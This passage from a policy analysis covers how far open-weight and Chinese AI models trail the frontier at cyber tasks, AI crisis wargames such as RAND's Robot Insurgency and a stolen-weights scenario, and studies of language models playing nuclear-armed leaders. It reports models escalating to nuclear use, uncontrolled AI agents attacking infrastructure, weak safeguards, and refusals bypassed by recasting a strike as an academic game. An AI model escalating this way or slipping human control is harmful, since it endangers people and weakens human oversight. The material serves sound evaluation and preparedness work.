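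The disagreement is largely about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country absolute power. If he's right, states have little reason to attack suddenly. But if research by AI produces a huge lead within months, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Resilience is useful in either case, so a government can start building it without knowing who is right.

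### What tests of Chinese models show

Evaluators can learn a lot about Chinese AI without spying, because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST says CAISI is also supposed to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's scores on six of its nine tests help to explain the difference between the two estimates.

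| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks |
| Software repairs, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, non-public test (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, semi-private test (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
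| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

DeepSeek's model does about as well as the American ones at mathematics and much worse at hacking and on the two tests that aren't fully public. The model may have overfitted to familiar tests, or DeepSeek may have reported only the tests that favored it. CAISI has its own reasons to find an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

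CAISI uses a statistical method that gives each model a single score for ability and each task a score for difficulty. In this method, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the gap between the two scores. A 200-point advantage in ability triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

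CAISI's single figure is an average that gives equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it doesn't show how much the model's ability varies between them. An analyst who cares mainly about cyberattacks should use the hacking score instead.

Chinese developers keep overtaking each other. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. CAISI and UK AISI later jointly tested its successor, Kimi K3. One test measured how far K3 could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

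### How long defenders have

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months at cyber tasks. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ran them ten times on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network it had used to test Mythos.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" |
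|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier and not a frontier model at hacking |

On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind. The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better, and using that range for planning is reasonable because an attacker will download the best model available. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they appeared in the tests.

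Suppose a closed model shows a new hacking ability on 1 April. If a downloadable equivalent follows four to seven months later, it would arrive between 1 August and 1 November. If the government first takes its full 30 days and a bank then needs two months to find and fix its flaws, the bank would finish around 1 July, one to four months before the downloadable model arrives.

| Date | What happens |
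|---|---|
| 1 April | A closed model first shows the ability |
| 1 May | The bank gets access to the model and starts looking for flaws |
| 1 July | The bank's software suppliers have written the fixes |
| 1 August | Earliest date for a downloadable equivalent |
| 1 October | The bank finishes installing the fixes, after three months |
| 1 November | Latest date for a downloadable equivalent |

The bank finishes repairs a month early if the lag is seven months, but two months late if it is four, with some systems still unrepaired in the meantime. Judging by the EU survey of IT service providers, three months for installation isn't pessimistic. The bank should plan for August and repair its most exposed systems first.

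Even August may be too late if someone steals the closed model or gets past its safeguards. But the wait could be longer than seven months. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in April. Moonshot planned to release K3's weights at the end of July, nearly four months after Mythos appeared, and K3 was still well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

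Cost affects who can use a model once it is available. A long attempt to attack UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised or estimated prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, but they might all get stuck at the same step.

None of this evidence measures the lag in biological weapons, persuasion or military planning. UK AISI tested only cyber abilities and says its results can't support conclusions about others. In CAISI's scores, the gap ranges from nothing in one mathematics competition to 39 percentage points in hacking. The gap in biology could also differ, for example because a developer can leave dangerous research papers out of a model's training data. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations'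 data to estimate a general gap of four to eight months between open and closed models. That is similar to the cyber figure, but a general average can't show how far behind open-weight models are at designing a pathogen.

### Intelligence on foreign AI

Public tests cover only what a foreign company has chosen to release. A government needs intelligence to find out whether the company has a better model in reserve, how many chips its country's armed forces control, or whether a missile unit has started using AI to choose targets.

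Under section 4(e) of the White House memorandum NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence must make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection and analysis. This covers the technology, from chips to finished applications, and how foreigners use it and their governments regulate it, where these threaten American security or competitiveness. The work should help in judging capability, access and adoption. It has no deadline, unlike most of the tasks around it in the memorandum.

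The memorandum also asks the Secretary of State for a strategy on working with allies, including sharing the findings "as appropriate". The joint test of K3 shows that sharing findings is fairly easy when anyone can download the model, but it will be harder when the evidence comes from a spy inside a laboratory.

The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force and so is well placed to connect this intelligence with policy on American developers. The Force's risk study covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, which overlap with RAND's concerns about wonder weapons, amateurs and independent AI. According to the public accounts, the Force did not ask how quickly foreign armed forces are adopting AI or whether the race itself could start a war.

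It should add both questions before it reports to Trump. It could also ask the analysts to state their confidence in each step separately, so that a good estimate of what a Chinese model can do doesn't make a guess about how China would use it seem more certain than it is. Intelligence may reveal what Chinese leaders believe now, but the leaders themselves may not know what they would do in a crisis, which is one reason officials run wargames.

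## Running crisis exercises with people and with models

Most wargames on AI are tabletop exercises, in which officials debate how to respond to a hypothetical crisis. Researchers have also started using AI models to play the leaders, which is cheaper and much easier to repeat.

### Designing an exercise

RAND's "Day After" exercises are a good template because they take only two hours and players don't need to prepare. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe the procedure. Between 10 and 16 players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The story unfolds over two turns. An agency planning its own exercise could follow these steps:

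1. **Choose a question.** "Are we ready for AI?" is too broad. "Who can get a developer to disconnect a data centre, and how quickly?" is narrow enough to answer in an afternoon.
2. **Write the scenario.** RAND sets its stories 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that little else has changed, so they can rely on what they know. Between the turns, the crisis gets worse or takes an unexpected direction.
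3. **Decide what the AI can do.** The designers should write down its abilities, costs and limits beforehand, using published test results where they exist. Otherwise the players may spend the session debating whether the story is possible.
4. **Assign the roles.** If the question involves a developer, its chief executive, security chief and top lawyer should be in the game. They should sit in a separate room, since a real company wouldn't tell officials everything. Serving executives know the most but may not want to show their company's weaknesses, so a former executive might be a better choice.
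5. **Set the rules for judging moves.** If a player orders a shutdown, an umpire has to decide whether it works. The umpire can rely on expert judgement, or set the odds in advance and roll dice. Either way, someone should write down the reasons, so reviewers can tell the players' decisions from the umpire's.
6. **Keep a record.** RAND's notetakers track what players disagree about and which abilities and plans they wish they had. It also helps to note when each player learned something and whom they told.
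7. **Review the results.** RAND's facilitators ask players at the end to reconsider their first decisions, and sometimes to work out what could have prevented the crisis. Analysts then compare notes from several runs. The agency should make a named person responsible for fixing each gap.

### A sample scenario: stolen weights

A fictional developer, Halcyon, discovers that someone has copied the weights of a model it plans to release next month. The designers assume that the model can take over a small, undefended company network in six out of ten attempts, the rate UK AISI measured for Mythos in May. They also assume that a thief could remove the model's safeguards within days.

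Halcyon's three leaders sit in one room, and officials from the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon sit in another. Each side has a secret: Halcyon plans to sell shares to the public in nine days, and the NSA has known for two weeks that a foreign intelligence service broke into one of Halcyon's suppliers.

| Time | News | Decisions | Gap the players may find |
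|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Two terabytes left Halcyon's network over 11 days. The file was encrypted, and nobody knows whether the thief has the key. | Halcyon decides whom to call, and whether to wait until it knows more. | The company has no agreed contact in government. |
| Day 1, afternoon | If Halcyon has called, its chief executive asks officials to keep the theft quiet. If not, the NSA finds signs of it. | Officials choose a lead agency, and decide whether to mention the supplier and warn the banks. | Several agencies think they are in charge, or none does. |
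| Day 6 | Hospitals in three states lose access to their records. Halcyon's model could have written the attack, but so could a rival's. | Officials decide whether to blame a foreign state. Halcyon decides whether to give defenders the model early. | Nobody can quickly tell which model was responsible. |
| Day 8 | A working copy of the model appears online for anyone to download. | Both sides decide what to tell allies, and which systems to repair first. | The plans assume that Halcyon can still switch the model off. |

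Day 1 is the first turn, and days 6 and 8 are the second. The two secrets test whether each side tells the other what it knows. If Halcyon waits until after the share sale to call, officials can ask what would have made it call sooner. If the NSA never mentions the supplier, officials can ask who had the authority to share that warning and why that person didn't.

### What exercises with people have found

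RAND ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times in spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials (7 from top posts and 10 staff), and the other 33 were analysts. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and have begun taking over factories.

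The players' advice depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed an uncontrolled AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, so players looked for steps that would help in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

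RAND's scenario hid the culprit in the first turn, so players naturally wanted to know who was responsible. Their preferred responses to different culprits were incompatible, which matters more because a wrong early guess could be hard to reverse. Players also doubted that the government could shut down only the most dangerous systems, or analyse a hostile AI without help from the companies that employ most of the experts. But RAND's list of participants has no category for developers, so these runs can't show how readily a company would help.

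In Europe, RAND worked with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, on exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer that the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting the government had made a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the ministers lost most of their influence over the situation.

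The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. A government can set that threshold in advance with little effort. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers, which would work only with developers that want the government's money.

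RAND has run many more of these exercises than it has described in detail. Rich Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. Industry leaders were among the players, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now claims to have run "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers another scenario, in which the proposals included better biological early warning and closer monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads. RAND could add to this by publishing what the industry leaders did when their company's interests conflicted with the government's.

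Intelligence Rising is a game about how a race to develop AI might unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with their countries'. These findings are facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, so they are better for suggesting what could go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

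Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

### When models play the leaders

In an influential early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues told five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to act as military or foreign policy leaders of invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. All five escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear escalation was rare. According to the same paper, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12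 newer models in 2025.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with Scale AI on a different approach. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. They swapped in different countries to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

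The same team turned to nuclear policy in August 2026. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), they asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They asked each version of every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using the weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers. Claude never recommended nuclear use, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

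The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent the model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An officer who asked such a question once couldn't tell that the next answer might be the opposite. Consistency doesn't make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

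In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play whole crises against each other. In each game, two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers were each led by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose one of 30 actions, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns. Each model played one side in 12 games against the others and both sides in one game against itself, which makes 14 sides. The table uses Payne's percentages to count how many of those sides reached each level.

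| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often when there was a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use on all eight sides it played with a deadline, compared with one of six without. It won six games with a deadline, but without one it lost every game against another model. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

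### How the rules shape the results

Payne concludes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. But several features of the game encouraged escalation:

- In general, the side that acts more forcefully gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. A side that makes a concession will usually lose ground.
- An all-out nuclear attack doesn't automatically destroy the attacker. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn.
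- Some of the instructions push players towards nuclear weapons. In one scenario, they say that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". The only model to choose all-out war deliberately, Gemini, did so in that scenario.
- Random accidents can turn a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen something less extreme.

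Payne counts level 450 and above as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher options, at 850 and 950, are threats. A side that only threatened to destroy cities could therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon.

Payne's best answer to such objections is that the three models behaved very differently under the same rules. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how often any of them would escalate under other rules. Payne also can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other scenario details, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without.

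GPT-5.2 was also tested in the nuclear benchmark, which allows a rough comparison of the two studies. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). A longer game alone can therefore make a model look much more dangerous. But game length can't explain why GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level every time it played a side with a deadline, so the scenarios or the rules must have mattered too.

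Small changes in wording also affect the benchmark results. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points. The rate rose by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM and didn't change significantly for the other five models. Changing the country that the models advised made a bigger difference. On average, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap may reflect countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

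In the 2025 benchmark, by contrast, models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The benchmark used older models and mostly tested conventional force, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an agency shouldn't assume that a model's bias for or against a country will carry over to a new version or a different kind of crisis.

A limited choice of answers can make a model look more hostile than it is. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time when the only options were yes and no. When the team added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 times they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Some of the refusals were probably objections to the terms offered.

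Other recent studies show how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a nuclear decision in the last round of a game. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game with no possibility of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine then played. This framing was necessary to study their reasoning, but it removed the refusals an official might see in practice. Jensen and colleagues note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

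*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about sovereignty over Greenland, played by eight models. All of them escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms greatly reduced escalation. The study counts harsh rhetoric, economic pressure, military posturing and leaving an alliance as escalation, so a high rate in this game indicates much milder behavior than a high rate in Payne's.

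### Do people do better, and does advice change anything?

The closest comparison between models and people comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models a simulated US–China crisis in 2024. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their decisions when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old. The 2025 benchmark paper also cites a wargame study in which using AI didn't necessarily lead to escalation.

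Neither Payne's study nor the nuclear benchmark included people doing the same tasks, so it's impossible to say how much of the escalation comes from the models. Military officers might also escalate if they had Payne's instructions and knew that whoever held more territory at the deadline would win everything. They might hesitate more than the models because they could imagine the victims, or less because they knew it was only a game.

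It would also be hard to say whether people or models had done better, because a crisis often has no correct answer. Predictions are easier to judge. Payne had each model forecast its opponent's next move, and Claude came within 50 points on the game's 1,000-point scale 66 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. Human players could make the same forecasts, and researchers could compare their errors with the models' without first agreeing on when to escalate.

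A model that advises people may have a very different effect from one that decides alone. In the benchmark, models make recommendations that nobody acts on, while in Payne's games no human can reject a bad idea. Most nuclear-armed states say that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the adviser's role is more realistic. A sensible commander might ignore a reckless recommendation but would find it harder to notice if a model drafting three options for a meeting left out a ceasefire.

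Researchers could test this fairly easily in RAND's exercises, because the players already discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared. They could give some groups options written by people and other groups options written by a model, without telling any group which kind it had. They could then compare what the groups recommended and whether anyone asked for a missing option.

### What one run or a thousand can show

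A single run can be enough to find a gap in a plan. If Halcyon's security chief doesn't know whom to call when weights are stolen, the plan needs a phone number, however likely a theft is. The players should still check afterwards that the gap is real, because the right official may have been absent from the exercise.

Repeating a crisis exercise can reveal more about how people respond to the scenario, but not how likely the scenario is. AI agents launched the attack in all four Robot Insurgency games because RAND wrote the story that way. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which may make them bolder or more careless than they would be in a real crisis.

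Rare events are hard to measure, even in a game. Claude played 14 sides and never started an all-out nuclear war. If each side were an independent trial, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run rate at which Claude would start one in those games would still run from 0 to about 23 per cent.

Human games are too slow and expensive to settle many questions of this kind. Suppose advice from a model raises the share of groups that threaten nuclear force from 20 to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 groups with the advice and 80 without it, or more than 1,900 people at 12 players per group. Girven's 52 runs covered nine scenarios, or about six runs of each. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs, which improved the discussion but made the runs harder to compare.

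Models can play hundreds of games quickly, so researchers can change one detail at a time and see which details affect the result. But running one model 500 times is more like questioning the same person 500 times than questioning 500 leaders. Researchers can measure that model's habits in that game very precisely this way, but the results may still be a poor guide to what a president would do.

The two methods work well together. Before inviting any officials, an agency could have several models play the stolen weights scenario a few hundred times, varying the thief, the date of the share sale and the information each side had. It could then look for outcomes the designers hadn't expected, discard the implausible ones, and put two or three of the rest to people who would have to deal with them. After fixing the gaps those people found, the agency should run the scenario again with new players,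 because the first group will already know whom to call.
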